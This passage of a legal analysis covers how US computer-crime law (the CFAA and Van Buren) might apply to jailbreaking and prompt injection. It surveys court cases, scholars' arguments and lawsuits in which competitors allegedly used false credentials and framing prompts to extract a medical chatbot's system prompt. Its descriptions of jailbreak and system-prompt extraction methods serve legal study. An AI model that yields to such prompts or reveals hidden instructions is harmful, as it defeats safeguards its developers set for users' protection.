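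In two 2016 rulings, the Ninth Circuit held that getting around a restriction did count as unauthorised access. In *Nosal II*, Nosal and two colleagues had left Korn/Ferry, and the firm had cancelled their logins. The colleagues then got back into the database with the password of Nosal's former assistant, who still worked there and had agreed to help. The court upheld Nosal's conviction for access without authorisation because the assistant could not give them permission that the firm had withdrawn. Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented, worried that the ruling would cover ordinary password sharing, such as a husband logging in to his wife's bank account at her request.

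In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the company Power Ventures used Facebook members' accounts, with the members' consent, to reach material on the site and post messages. The court held that Power could reasonably have relied on that consent at first, but that the consent was no longer enough after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop, and Power was liable for continuing.

Many scholars dislike giving letters this power, because a company could use one to threaten a journalist or researcher who collects data from its website. Ohm defends it, arguing that a password has legal force only because the law grants it, and that an owner who identifies an unwelcome user and writes to them has refused access just as clearly. He is persuasive about notice, but a letter also lets an owner single out one critic and put that person alone at risk of prosecution, whereas a password applies to everyone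 who lacks it.

### Exploiting a flaw: *Morris* and *Kane*

Unlike these defendants, Robert Morris tricked programs into misbehaving. In November 1988, as a graduate student at Cornell, he released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It multiplied much faster than he had planned and brought machines to a halt at universities and military sites across the country. The worm spread partly through flaws in Sendmail, which transfers e-mail between computers, and the finger daemon, which answers requests for basic information about a computer's users. Both programs were open to outsiders. The worm also guessed passwords.

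Morris had legitimate accounts at several universities. He argued that he had at most exceeded his authorised access, which the provision in his case did not cover. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in 1991 because he had not used Sendmail or the finger daemon in any way related to their intended functions. Instead of sending mail or looking up users, he had found holes in both programs that gave him a way into other computers. The court also said the trial judge did not need to define "authorization" for the jury, because the word was "of common usage, without any technical or ambiguous meaning". Appeals courts disagreed about its meaning over the next thirty years, which suggests that it was less clear than the court thought.

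Lawyers call this reasoning the intended-function test. Taken literally, the test is very broad, because people constantly use software in ways its makers never planned. *Morris* can be read more narrowly. The worm ran on machines where Robert Morris had no account, and a court could reach the same result today by asking whether those machines were closed to him.

In *United States v. Kane*, the defendants used video poker machines in an unintended way but entered nothing that was closed to them. In 2009 John Kane, a Las Vegas gambler, found a bug in a common machine called the Game King. If a player won a hand at a low stake, moved between games in a certain order and raised the stake, the machine would pay out the old win again at the higher stake. Kane and his friend Andre Nestor collected large sums this way in several casinos. They did not open the machines or attach anything to them.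 The bug required an optional feature, which they asked casino staff to switch on.

Prosecutors charged the two men with wire fraud and with a CFAA offence that combines unauthorised access with intent to defraud. The prosecutors argued that the casinos had authorised customers to play poker but not to exploit a fault. The defence answered that Kane and Nestor had pressed only buttons that any customer was entitled to press. After the judge asked how the CFAA charge could survive *Nosal I*, the government dropped it in 2013, and it later dropped the rest of the case. There was no appeal, so *Kane* set no binding precedent, but it shows that federal prosecutors were willing to treat a sequence of ordinary button presses as hacking.

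James Grimmelmann, a law professor who wrote about the prosecution while it was under way, observed that every CFAA defendant has a version of the same defence, which *Norms of Computer Trespass* quotes: "You say I shouldn't have done it, but the computer said I could!" The defence can't always succeed, because the computers that Morris attacked also did what his code instructed. The gates-up-or-down test offers a way to separate the two cases, since Morris entered machines he had no right to enter, while Kane used a machine that was open to him and got a result its owner did not want.

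### Real barriers and speed bumps

Kerr's theory is an attempt to explain when a barrier counts as a gate. Criminal trespass statutes are nearly as vague as the CFAA. New York's forbids a person to enter premises "unlawfully", which it defines as without licence or privilege. That definition doesn't clarify which entries are forbidden, but people can tell because they share norms about entering other people's space. In Kerr's account, these norms depend on the nature of the space, the means of entry and the context. A stranger may enter a flower shop through its unlocked front door on a weekday afternoon, but not through a skylight, and may not enter a back room marked "Employees Only". The same stranger may not enter a private house just because the door is open. Courts protect homes so strongly that some have treated entry by trickery as trespass even where the householder agreed to it.

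Online norms are newer and people still dispute them, so Kerr wants judges to choose good rules and let norms develop around them. He argues that the web is open by default, because anyone who puts up a page invites the world to request it. Access should therefore be unauthorised only when someone gets past an authentication check. Anything weaker is a speed bump that may slow or annoy visitors, but getting around it is not trespass. Kerr's examples of speed bumps are hard-to-guess web addresses, limits that depend on cookies (small files that a site stores in a visitor's browser), and blocks on a visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection).

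Kerr's rule gives definite answers in some cases that courts left unresolved. Two men ran a program that collected more than 100,000 e-mail addresses from pages that the site's owner had assumed nobody would find. An appeals court reversed one conviction because the trial had taken place in the wrong district, without deciding whether the men had broken the CFAA. Under Kerr's rule they had not, because the pages did not check visitors' identities. A company that got past Ticketmaster's barrier against automated bulk buying would not have broken it either, if the barrier checked only whether a visitor was human. Under the rule, logging in to a cancelled account is unauthorised. Opening a new account after a ban may or may not be, and whether using a shared password is authorised depends on whether the borrower stays within what the account holder wanted.

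Such a clear rule leaves some sensitive information unprotected because its owner was careless. Kerr accepts this because criminal law is severe and owners can always add a login. Goldman is less sure about IP blocks. He has always thought them persuasive evidence that an owner has withdrawn access, though perhaps only for the blocked address. He gives little weight to the files that website owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away, because obeying them is voluntary.

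The Ninth Circuit came close to Kerr's position in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. hiQ copied profiles that LinkedIn members had left visible to anyone and sold analyses of them to employers. LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter telling it to stop and used technical measures to block it, and hiQ sued for a ruling that it was not breaking the law. The Supreme Court sent the case back for reconsideration after *Van Buren*, and in April 2022 the Ninth Circuit again sided with hiQ. The judges reasoned that Congress had passed the CFAA against something like breaking and entering, so it protects information that an owner has made private through "a permission requirement of some sort". A page that anyone can read without logging in has no such requirement, and a letter cannot create one. Power Ventures, by contrast, lost because Facebook kept its members' accounts behind passwords.

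*hiQ* was a ruling on a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court makes before trial. The judges decided only that hiQ had raised serious questions about whether the CFAA applied.

### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

The most important recent decision on gates came from the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Nicole Durenleau managed compliance for the debt collector National Recovery Agency (NRA). In January 2021, while she was at home with Covid, her supervisor found that a state licence had expired and had to be renewed that day to avoid a hearing. Durenleau had forgotten the password she needed, so she gave her login to Jamie Badaczewski, a colleague in marketing. At the office, Badaczewski opened a spreadsheet of Durenleau's passwords and sent her the right one. The next day Badaczewski e-mailed her the whole spreadsheet, first to a private address,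 apparently by mistake. NRA's policies forbade employees to share passwords, and the company sued both women under the CFAA.

Business Law Today's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* reports that the court ruled for the women, holding that "absent evidence of code-based hacking" an employer cannot use the CFAA against current employees for breaking its computer policies. Judge Thomas Ambro wrote that the gates were up, even if NRA's policies were road signs telling the women to turn around.

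NRA Group's *Application for Recall and Stay of the Mandate* (2025), filed at the Supreme Court, makes two objections that have some merit. The first is that the judges dwelt on the women's innocent purpose, although purpose is supposed to be irrelevant under *Van Buren*. This is fair, but it does not change the result, because the court also found that both women had access as employees. The second, which is harder to answer, is that Badaczewski used Durenleau's password to reach files that she had no permission of her own to see. The court replied that she had access with Durenleau's credentials, but in *Nosal II* the owner of the password had also consented. The two decisions are consistent only because Korn/Ferry had expressly revoked the access of Nosal's group, while NRA still employed Badaczewski.

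The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 30 March 2026, according to Mealey's *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026). Such a refusal sets no precedent, so the question in footnote 8 remains open outside the Third Circuit.

In *CDK Global v. Tekion*, a judge in the Northern District of California gave a contract more weight. CDK sells software that car dealers use to run their businesses. When dealers moved to Tekion, a competitor, a data company called InDesign logged in to CDK's system with their credentials to extract their data. The system was not public, since CDK required a password and accepted connections only from approved dealer networks. The judge assumed that the dealers' permission would normally amount to authorisation. But in December 2024 a dealer told InDesign that the dealer's contract with CDK forbade such sharing, and from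 then on InDesign allegedly knew that the dealers had no permission to give. In July 2025 the judge let the claim proceed on that basis, adding that CDK did not have to send a warning letter first.

A contract term therefore helped to decide who was authorised to pass a technical gate. The ruling is limited, because the judge had to assume that CDK's allegations were true, and because the term governed who could enter the system at all, not what a permitted user could do there.

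A third case concerned the first element, access. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser assistant that shops on Amazon through a customer's own account. Amazon told it to stop. In March 2026 a district judge, relying on *Power Ventures*, ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. The Ninth Circuit vacated that order on 4 August. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the decision depended on whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief against Amazon's position, says in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* that the court's answer was that the customer accesses Amazon, with help from Perplexity's tool. The case went back to the district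 court.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

Department of Justice policy limits federal prosecutors more tightly than the courts have. In May 2022 the department replaced its 2014 policy on CFAA charges with a new one that all federal prosecutors must follow. The new policy appears in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a section of the department's manual.

A prosecutor may charge access "without authorization" only if the defendant had no permission from anyone able to grant it and knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. The conditions for charging someone with exceeding authorised access are stricter. Code or configuration must divide the computer into areas, such as files, folders, accounts or databases. The defendant must have been allowed into some areas and unconditionally barred from others, and must have knowingly entered a barred one. In both cases, the prosecution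 must also serve the department's aims of protecting privacy and security.

Breaking a website's terms of service is not enough alone for a charge. The policy rules out charges for embellishing a dating profile, inventing accounts on hiring or housing websites, using a pseudonym where a social network forbids it, or checking sports scores at work. Prosecutors also may not argue that breaking a term automatically ended a user's permission. A narrow exception covers contracts or policies that bar someone from particular files or accounts in all circumstances. This exception can be reconciled with the requirement that code divide the computer into areas if code has to create the areas but a contract can settle who may enter them. The department also treats a clear letter revoking permission as effective once the defendant has received and understood it, which is close to Ohm's position.

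Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly entered a closed computer or area "in order to obtain or alter information stored there". Misusing information or services that the defendant had permission to obtain does not qualify. But the barrier need not be strong. Security technology that failed to stop a defendant can still help show that they knew they were unwelcome, and the policy says the technology "all too often" permits the illegal access.

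The policy also tells prosecutors, for the first time, to decline cases of good-faith security research. The definition comes from a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. It covers accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm to anyone. The researcher must also use the findings mainly to improve the safety or security of the class of devices or services the computer belongs to, or of their users. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify. In other cases, prosecutors weigh the sensitivity of the system, the harm to victims, any link to a larger crime or to national security, and the need for deterrence, which may be greater if the technique is new.

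Before bringing charges, prosecutors must consult the Justice Department's computer crime section. If that section advises against a charge of exceeding authorised access, prosecutors need approval from the office of the Deputy Attorney General, the department's second-ranking official.

The manual still contained the May 2022 text in May 2026. But it is internal guidance, which defendants cannot enforce in court and the department can change without Congress's approval. It does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue under the CFAA, and all fifty states have their own computer crime laws.

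## The argument that a jailbreak is unauthorised access, and the objections

Several years before most people had used a chatbot, legal scholars were asking whether tricking a machine-learning system is hacking. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) applied the CFAA to five invented incidents in which someone misleads such a system without breaking into it. In one, the founder of a driverless-car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant so that its cars misread them, and one crashes. Calo and colleagues thought a court could rule either way on whether the CFAA applied. It almost certainly would have applied if the founder had caused the crash by breaking into the cars' software. But he got past no security protocol, and it seemed a stretch to call an altered road sign a command sent to a computer.

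The incident closest to a jailbreak involves a medical model. A European drug company trains it on patients' data to help doctors choose doses, then releases it in the United States. An employee with permission to use the model works out the private training data from its answers. The company presumably never expected this, but Calo and colleagues point out that the employee had not accessed the model without authorisation. He had "merely queried the model" in a surprising way.

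Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, analysed eight types of attack while *Van Buren* was still before the Supreme Court. They imagined a paying customer of an image-recognition service who could only send queries and read the results. At the time, some courts found unauthorised access only if the defendant had got past a technical barrier. Under that narrow interpretation, no attack that used only queries was unauthorised access, whether the customer fooled the classifier, inferred private training data, copied the model or made it do a task its builder never intended. Under the broader interpretation, breaking the terms of use was enough, and only fooling the classifier was clearly not unauthorised access. Attacks on the software around the model were violations under both interpretations.

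The paper predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow interpretation, and in 2021 it largely did. The paper also predicted that this would improve security, because companies that could not rely on their terms of use would have to build better technical protection. But the argument that a jailbreak is a crime depends on a chatbot's rules about which answers a customer can have, and the paper's image classifier had no such rules.

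### Kilovaty's argument

Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, argues that a jailbreak meets every element of the offence. His argument has five premises:

1. The model runs on a protected computer.
2. The user writes the prompt deliberately.
3. The restrictions on the model's answers are gates made of code.
4. Getting past such a gate is unauthorised access.
5. The text that the model then writes is information obtained from the computer.

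The first premise is true of any commercial chatbot, since practically every computer connected to the internet is protected. It does not help the case against someone who runs a downloaded open model on their own machine. That machine may also be a protected computer, but its owner has permission to use all of it.

Kilovaty has put the fourth premise in two ways. In his 2024 essay, he describes a jailbreak as access without authorisation. *Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025) argues instead that the attacker reaches "portions of the AI" that the developers did not authorise, and so exceeds authorised access. The later version fits the statute better, because a person who logs in to their own account is authorised to be there, and a prosecutor would have to show that they reached a part of the system they were not authorised to access.

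### Deliberate prompts

Kilovaty infers intent from the wording of a prompt. In his example, a model wrote a social media post encouraging drunk driving only after researchers added to the request a string of letters and symbols that nobody would type by accident. A story or a role is weaker evidence of intent, because people often ask chatbots for stories, and Kilovaty accepts that some users may manipulate a model without meaning to. A series of reworded requests after several refusals would be stronger evidence.

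According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, courts take "intentionally" in the CFAA to mean that the act was the defendant's conscious objective, and generally do not ask whether the defendant wanted to harm anyone. A researcher who breaks in to find a flaw has therefore acted intentionally, and a good motive is no defence.

The second premise therefore holds for many jailbreaks, but it gives little support to the rest of the argument. Van Buren searched the police database deliberately and for a corrupt reason, but the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because he had permission to search it. Likewise, a user's determination to get an answer doesn't show that the answer was behind a gate.

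### Whether a refusal is a gate

Kilovaty's third premise is that every generative AI system has code that separates permitted from forbidden content. But most jailbreaks must overcome a trained refusal, which is not "hard-coded" in the way he describes. CNAS, a Washington think tank, likewise writes that developers' models are "trained to refuse" (2026).

Kilovaty would reply that the kind of code hardly matters. He notes that the CFAA and the cases on it make little distinction between types of code that protect a computer against unauthorised outsiders. This is right about outsiders, since even a badly written login page is a barrier to them. But subscribers already have access to the service, and it is unclear whether the code keeps them out of any part of it or just shapes what the service does for them.

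Kilovaty also raises Kerr's distinction between a real barrier and a speed bump, and asks how good an AI system's code would have to be to count as a real barrier. He finds this hard to answer and suggests that the law may need a new approach based more on the user's state of mind and the content generated. But Kerr's distinction depends on whether a barrier checks who is asking, not on how well it works. A password is therefore a real barrier even if anyone could guess it, and a filter that checks only what users ask is a speed bump even if it stops 99% of attempts. On this view, better filters would not turn jailbreaks into crimes. Kilovaty's alternative is hard to fit to the access offence, because *Van Buren* made the user's purpose irrelevant and the offence does not depend on how dangerous the information is.

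In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr (June 2026) repeated his view while commenting on Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's shopping assistant, which was then on appeal. He takes *Power Ventures* and *hiQ* together to mean that a provider's limits matter if and only if there is an authentication gate. A chatbot company could try to use that rule, since most of its customers have to log in. But the limit in *Power Ventures* was Facebook's refusal to let a particular company in. The police database in *Van Buren* also required a login, and the department's limit on the reasons for a search still did not count.

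*Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) also discusses this lawsuit. Amazon used technical measures to block Perplexity's assistant, but the customers' own passwords remained valid. Wu calls a restriction on the means of authorised access "a terms-of-service limit dressed in code", and adds that *Van Buren* left open whether limits unrelated to credentials are gates. A chatbot's filter similarly rejects a message while the sender's account stays open.

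Wu also relies on *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, a 2018 Ninth Circuit decision under California's computer crime law. Rimini, which provided support to Oracle's customers, downloaded Oracle's support files for them with automated tools that Oracle's terms forbade. The court found no violation, because the customers were entitled to the files and only the method broke the rules. That reasoning would help a novelist whose harmless scene the model refused by mistake, but not someone who gets an answer that the developer withholds from every user of the public model, since that person is not entitled to the answer by any method.

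The difference between those two users affects how *Van Buren* applies. Many refusals depend on the apparent purpose of a request. When a user lies about being a nurse to learn a lethal dose, the company's complaint is that the user sought the answer for the wrong reason, which was also the police department's complaint about Van Buren. A filter that blocks a subject regardless of the user's purpose is more like a closed folder, especially if the company opens the subject to vetted biologists. Kilovaty's third premise is therefore most plausible for these strict filters and least plausible for refusals that depend on context, which are the ones role-play and framing mostly exploit.

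### Whether the user enters anything

Even if a filter is a gate, getting past it is access only if the user enters something. *Van Buren* described access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one, such as a file or folder. The Ninth Circuit relied on that definition in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* in August 2026. In a passage that Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* reprints, Judge Milan D. Smith, Jr. found that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions to the assistant.

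A chatbot's user enters the service by logging in, before typing any prompt. Kilovaty's argument requires the jailbreak to be a further entry into another part of the AI, and it is hard to say which part that could be. The same weights produce a polite complaint to a manager and the waiter's insult. Each prompt leads to a different calculation, but no part of the model is reserved for users with higher permissions.

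Kilovaty compares prompt injection to SQL injection. Both attacks use text to make a system do something that its code normally prevents, and Kerr has written that SQL injection is "unauthorized and illegal". Kilovaty concludes there is a strong case for treating prompt injection the same way.

Kerr's reasons for that verdict apply much less well to a jailbreak. Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions* quotes him as saying that SQL injection is contrary to the intended function of the web browser and that it violates "the trespass norms surrounding the proper means of access to information on the server". An ordinary jailbreaker gives instructions through a box meant for instructions, and obtains no stored records. A court that looked only at intended function could still say that the developer never meant the model to give the withheld answer, but that test would also have made the gamblers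 in *Kane* hackers.

IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* describes work at the University of California, Berkeley, on "structured queries", which are meant to give language models the kind of protection that databases have. Even if they worked perfectly, they would not stop an ordinary jailbreak, because the user is one of the people whose instructions the model is supposed to follow.

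The comparison to SQL injection holds when a prompt extracts another customer's records from a connected database, because the records already existed and the attacker had no permission to see them. Kilovaty applies the comparison to all prompt injection, including requests that only make a model write something new.

### Whether new text is information obtained

Kilovaty's fifth premise is that it matters little whether the information was stored or the model generated it on the spot. Courts do read "obtains information" broadly. A chatbot's reply is information in the everyday sense, and the user gets it from the company's computer.

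The definition of exceeding authorised access is narrower. It covers information "in the computer" that the person is not entitled to obtain or alter. The waiter's speech was not in the computer when the user asked for it. The model composed it only after receiving the request, and could have produced thousands of different speeches. The speech was briefly in the server's memory before it reached the screen, but the server had just written it for this user and was about to send it to them, which is hardly what the Supreme Court meant by a file that is off limits.

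Memorised text fits Kilovaty's premise better. If a prompt makes a model reproduce somebody's private e-mail from its training data, the e-mail existed beforehand and the weights in some sense contain it. Working instructions for a weapon may fall in between, since the model can combine facts from many public sources into a document that nobody has written before. Such a document may be far more dangerous than the e-mail, but that does not mean it was stored in a closed part of the computer.

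Kilovaty acknowledges a related problem with punishment. A first offence can become a felony if the information is worth more than $5,000, but it is unclear how a court would value malicious code that a chatbot wrote in a few seconds. The statute also treats a customer list and a computer virus alike, although the main worry about jailbreaks is dangerous rather than confidential material. He suggests that the law may eventually have to distinguish the two.

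He would reserve prosecution for a limited set of harmful cases, such as malicious code and sexual images of children, but his premises also make minor cases criminal. If getting past a content restriction is unauthorised access, a teenager who coaxes a chatbot into swearing has committed a federal misdemeanour, even if prosecutors choose not to bring charges.

### What counts as an area

*Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), by Siva Kumar and two colleagues, concludes that "a reasonable case can be made" that prompt injection violates the CFAA, though it does not treat the matter as settled. All three had worked on the 2020 paper, which found that attacks made up of queries were not unauthorised access under the narrow interpretation. By 2024, chatbots had filters and hidden instructions, and *Van Buren* had made the liability of a person with valid access depend on which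 areas of the computer are closed to them.

The Supreme Court's examples of areas were files, folders and databases, which have clear boundaries. A chatbot can be divided in several ways. The text box could be one area, the system prompt another and the underlying model a third, or the whole service could be a single area.

None of this matters if the person has no valid access. Someone who bypasses a login page and then uses a prompt to extract information has accessed a computer without authorisation, and Siva Kumar and colleagues answer "clearly yes" to the question of liability. The break-in makes this person liable, whatever they then ask the chatbot.

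For a user with a valid account, the authors find two readings of *Van Buren*, which support opposite results.

On the entry reading, access is unauthorised only if the user enters an area where they have no right to be. The Supreme Court cited *United States v. Valle*, in which a court described exceeding authorisation as "entering an area of the computer" that the person's authorisation did not cover. In *hiQ*, the Ninth Circuit compared hacking to breaking and entering, which supports the same reading. A user who types into the chat box and reads the reply has not entered such an area. Siva Kumar and colleagues compare this user to a thief who stays outside a house and, speaking through the closed door, tricks the person inside into revealing a secret.

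Under the information reading, a person can be liable without entering. The paper cites another passage in *Van Buren*, which says that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information "located in particular areas of the computer" that are off limits to them. The thief outside the door would then be liable, because the secret was in a room closed to him. A password would certainly put an area off limits, but a court might decide that a safety filter or a term of service does too.

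Suppose a bookshop's chatbot has a system prompt listing the largest discount it may offer on each title, and a customer persuades it to print the list. On the entry reading, this is not an offence, because the customer has only used the chat box. On the information reading, it may be one, because the customer has obtained part of a system prompt that the shop kept from customers.

Neither reading works well if a court takes it to its limit. A strict entry reading would excuse SQL injection, since that attacker also types into a box open to everyone and reads what comes back. A loose information reading would let a company put anything off limits just by saying so, which is close to the rule the Supreme Court rejected. Courts are likely to settle between the two and ask whether the information was stored somewhere the person had no permission to see, however they got it out.

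An ordinary jailbreak would not meet that test, and it is hard to fit even under the information reading, because a newly written answer was not located in any area. A court could avoid this problem by treating the underlying model as an off-limits area. But the model also writes the permitted answers, so every customer would be entering an off-limits area whenever they used the service.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also consider the theory that a language model is just a more powerful database. The model might then have no separate areas, only the database and the data in it, and they think this would increase the scope of liability. But it could just as easily reduce that scope, because if the model is a single area that a subscriber may query, the subscriber is entitled to any output under the gates-up-or-down test.

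Other scholars agree that the law is unsettled. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) says that how the CFAA applies to attacks on AI remains "a significant open question", although it reads *Van Buren* as protecting people who have some access and use it in ways the owner dislikes. Khanna, who writes about text planted for AI agents to read, finds that a strict reading of *Van Buren* leaves a gap in the law, and wants Congress to fill it by amending the definition of exceeding authorised access. The amendment would be unnecessary if Kilovaty's reading were clearly correct.

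### Prompts as speech

A jailbreak is usually a few sentences of ordinary English, so a defendant could argue that punishing it violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. Siva Kumar and colleagues develop this defence. Courts have held that even computer source code is protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and a request for a scene in a novel would seem to have a stronger claim to that protection.

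The protection for code is limited, however. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 case about software for copying DVDs, the Second Circuit treated code as part expression and part function, which gives the government more room to regulate what the code does. The court also discussed an earlier case in which it had found no constitutionally protected speech in trading software whose users were meant to follow its instructions mechanically. A prosecutor could argue that a prompt is an instruction of this kind, particularly if the user knows exactly what it will make the model do.

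The closest precedent that Siva Kumar and colleagues found is *MBTA v. Anderson*. In 2008, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned a conference talk on how to ride Boston's underground for free, and the transit authority sued them. The authority relied on the CFAA's ban on knowingly transmitting a "program, information, code, or command" that damages a computer, and claimed that giving the talk would be such a transmission. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, defended the students and argued that this reading conflicted with the First Amendment.

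Judge George O'Toole thought the authority's reading was probably wrong. He noted that "information" appears in the statute beside the more technical terms "program", "code" and "command", and so probably means something similar. The case settled before he wrote an opinion. His remarks would help a jailbreaker less than they helped the students, who planned to speak to people, because a prompt goes to a computer and makes it do something.

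If a court accepted that a prompt is speech, Siva Kumar and colleagues expect it would apply at least intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it was pursuing an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. They doubt that a damage claim based on a plain English instruction to ignore prior directions would pass that test. Courts also prefer to interpret statutes to avoid constitutional problems, so the speech argument could persuade a judge to read the CFAA narrowly without striking down any of it.

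The speech objection is weaker against a claim of unauthorised access, because the offence is entering a computer and words may only be the means. A password is also words, and nobody has a right to type a stolen one. But this reply assumes that the user has entered something. If a jailbreaker with a valid account has gained no new access, the only thing left to punish is what they said to the model. The speech objection therefore adds most where the access claim is already weak.

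Judges may prefer to settle such cases on the words of the statute. In *Sandvig v. Sessions*, academic researchers who wanted to test whether employment websites discriminate by race and gender asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to rule in advance that the CFAA could not apply to them. They planned to give the sites false information, which the sites' terms forbade. In 2020 the judge found that their plans would not break the act, and so did not need to decide their First Amendment claim. The researchers' false profiles resemble a framing attack because both give a computer false information about who is using it and why.

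### Fair notice

A criminal statute has to let people know what it forbids. Users can easily tell that a login page bars them, because no one gets past it without a password. A trained refusal is a less clear barrier, because a model can refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next, and its refusals can change between releases. A user who gets an answer at the first attempt may never learn that the company meant to withhold it.

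The Ninth Circuit took this concern seriously in the Perplexity case. According to the passages in Techdirt, the judges warned against turning everyday activity into a federal crime, and declined to adopt Amazon's interpretation partly because courts must take care "to ensure defendants are on notice". They limited their decision to the facts before them, so it does not settle anything about jailbreaks. But it suggests that judges on that court would hesitate to accept a theory that could make many ordinary chatbot users criminals.

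A prosecutor could answer that a refusal is notice. If a chatbot refuses a request and the user comes back with a story, the user knows that the company objects, much as Power Ventures knew after receiving Facebook's letter. This argument is reasonable for someone who tries 50 versions of a request for malware, but it is less convincing as a general rule, because models also refuse harmless requests and developers expect users to explain themselves. A nurse who responds to a refusal by explaining that she works on a ward is using the product as intended. Unlike a letter withdrawing permission, a refusal usually leaves the user free to continue the conversation.

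In 2018, Calo and colleagues described a similar problem with drawing lines. They wanted the law to cover people who endanger others by tricking a driverless car, but to tolerate people who wear make-up that defeats face recognition to avoid being watched. Because both groups use much the same technique, a rule against tricking machines would cover them both. A rule based on harm would need wording that the CFAA's access offence does not contain. Kilovaty, who wants to separate serious jailbreaks from trivial ones, faces the same difficulty.

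### Verdicts on five of the test cases

The two readings of *Van Buren* can now be applied to the first five test cases. The verdicts concern only the CFAA's access offence.

| Case | Entry reading | Information reading |
|---|---|---|
| A: uses a stolen API key | Violation | Violation |
| B: registers with another person's professional credentials | Probably a violation | Probably a violation |
| C: uses a fictional frame to get a withheld answer | No violation | Weak case for a violation |
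| D: coaxes out the system prompt | No violation | Arguable violation |
| E: gets another customer's records through the assistant | Uncertain | Probably a violation |

The thief in case A is not acting for the key's owner and has no authorisation, so there is no need to ask about areas. The result could differ if the owner had lent the key. Kerr argues that a person who borrows someone's credentials is authorised only while acting as that person's agent, like an employee who uses a key to the boss's house to feed the pets.

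The applicant in case B has a better defence, because the provider approved the account and the applicant logs in with their own password. But the provider meant to admit a particular biologist, and the applicant is somebody else. The provider is restricting who may enter rather than why they enter, which *Van Buren* allows. The researchers in *Sandvig* also planned to give false information, but employment websites generally let anyone register, whereas this programme exists to check identities. Some doubt remains because courts have not settled when lying to get permission makes that permission invalid.

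Case C is the ordinary jailbreak. On the entry reading, the user has used only the chat box. On the information reading, a prosecutor would have to persuade the court that a refusal or a filter puts an answer off limits, and that an answer can be located in an area of the computer before the model has written it. A strict filter on a subject reserved for vetted users makes the first point easier to argue, but not the second.

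Case D avoids the second problem because the system prompt exists before the user asks for it. The builder also meant to hide it from everyone, so the restriction does not depend on purpose. The defence would argue that the builder gave the text to a model that answers customers' questions, with no permission check in between, and that security guidance advises against treating a system prompt as a secret. A court that required some form of authentication would accept that defence.

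In case E, the neighbour's gas bill is a record in a database, and the customer has no permission to see it. This is close to the Supreme Court's examples, so the information reading points to a violation. On the entry reading, the customer could say that only the supplier's assistant opened the database. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the Perplexity case may weaken that defence, because the judges treated Perplexity's assistant as a tool and its user as the person who accessed Amazon's computers. But Perplexity's assistant ran on the user's own machine, while the gas supplier runs its assistant itself and gave it the right to read every bill.

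## Lawsuits that called prompting a form of hacking

In 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, asked American courts to treat requests for a system prompt as a form of computer fraud. Between February and June it sued three competitors, Pathway Medical, Doximity and Veracity Health, over what they had typed into the chatbot. It accused Pathway and Doximity of registering with other people's medical identifiers and then trying to talk the chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions. The first act resembles case B above and the second resembles case D. A court could find that only the first was unauthorised access, but OpenEvidence's lawyers pleaded them together.

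### The complaint against Pathway Medical

OpenEvidence offers two versions of its chatbot. Members of the public may ask two questions a week of a model trained on a smaller dataset. Registered healthcare providers may ask the company's strongest model as many questions as they like for free. To register, they must give their name, e-mail address, profession, specialty and National Provider Identifier (NPI), a ten-digit number that a federal agency assigns to healthcare providers in the United States.

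OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets*, filed in the Massachusetts federal court on 26 February 2025, alleges that Louis Mullie registered in late September 2024 with the National Provider Identifier of a real medical professional in Florida. Mullie, who lives in Canada, is a co-founder and the chief medical officer of Pathway. According to the complaint, about six weeks later he sent the chatbot dozens of prompts to try to get its system prompt.

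The complaint quotes eight of these prompts. Most are simple framing attacks that use a medical question as cover for a different request. Some start with the side effects of a drug and then change the subject to the chatbot's instructions. Others redefine a medical word so that asking for the instructions looks like asking for a prescription. OpenEvidence calls the attacks "sophisticated and coordinated", but at least one seems to be a stock example, because it refers to a translation that nobody had asked for. Mullie also typed a gamers' taunt, which OpenEvidence treats as proof of malice. The complaint itself acknowledges that the same taunt appears in published articles about prompt injection, so he may have been copying them.

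OpenEvidence sued under the CFAA and also for theft of trade secrets, circumvention of copyright protections, breach of contract and unfair competition. Its CFAA claim begins with the NPI, alleging that the defendants got in by impersonating a medical professional and then "leveraged their unauthorized access" to go after trade secrets with prompts. On this theory, the registration is the unlawful entry, and the prompts only show what the defendants did once inside. The next paragraph of the complaint also lists the prompts among the ways the defendants bypassed OpenEvidence's "access controls and other protections". That is close to Kilovaty's theory, in which the prompt itself is the unlawful entry.

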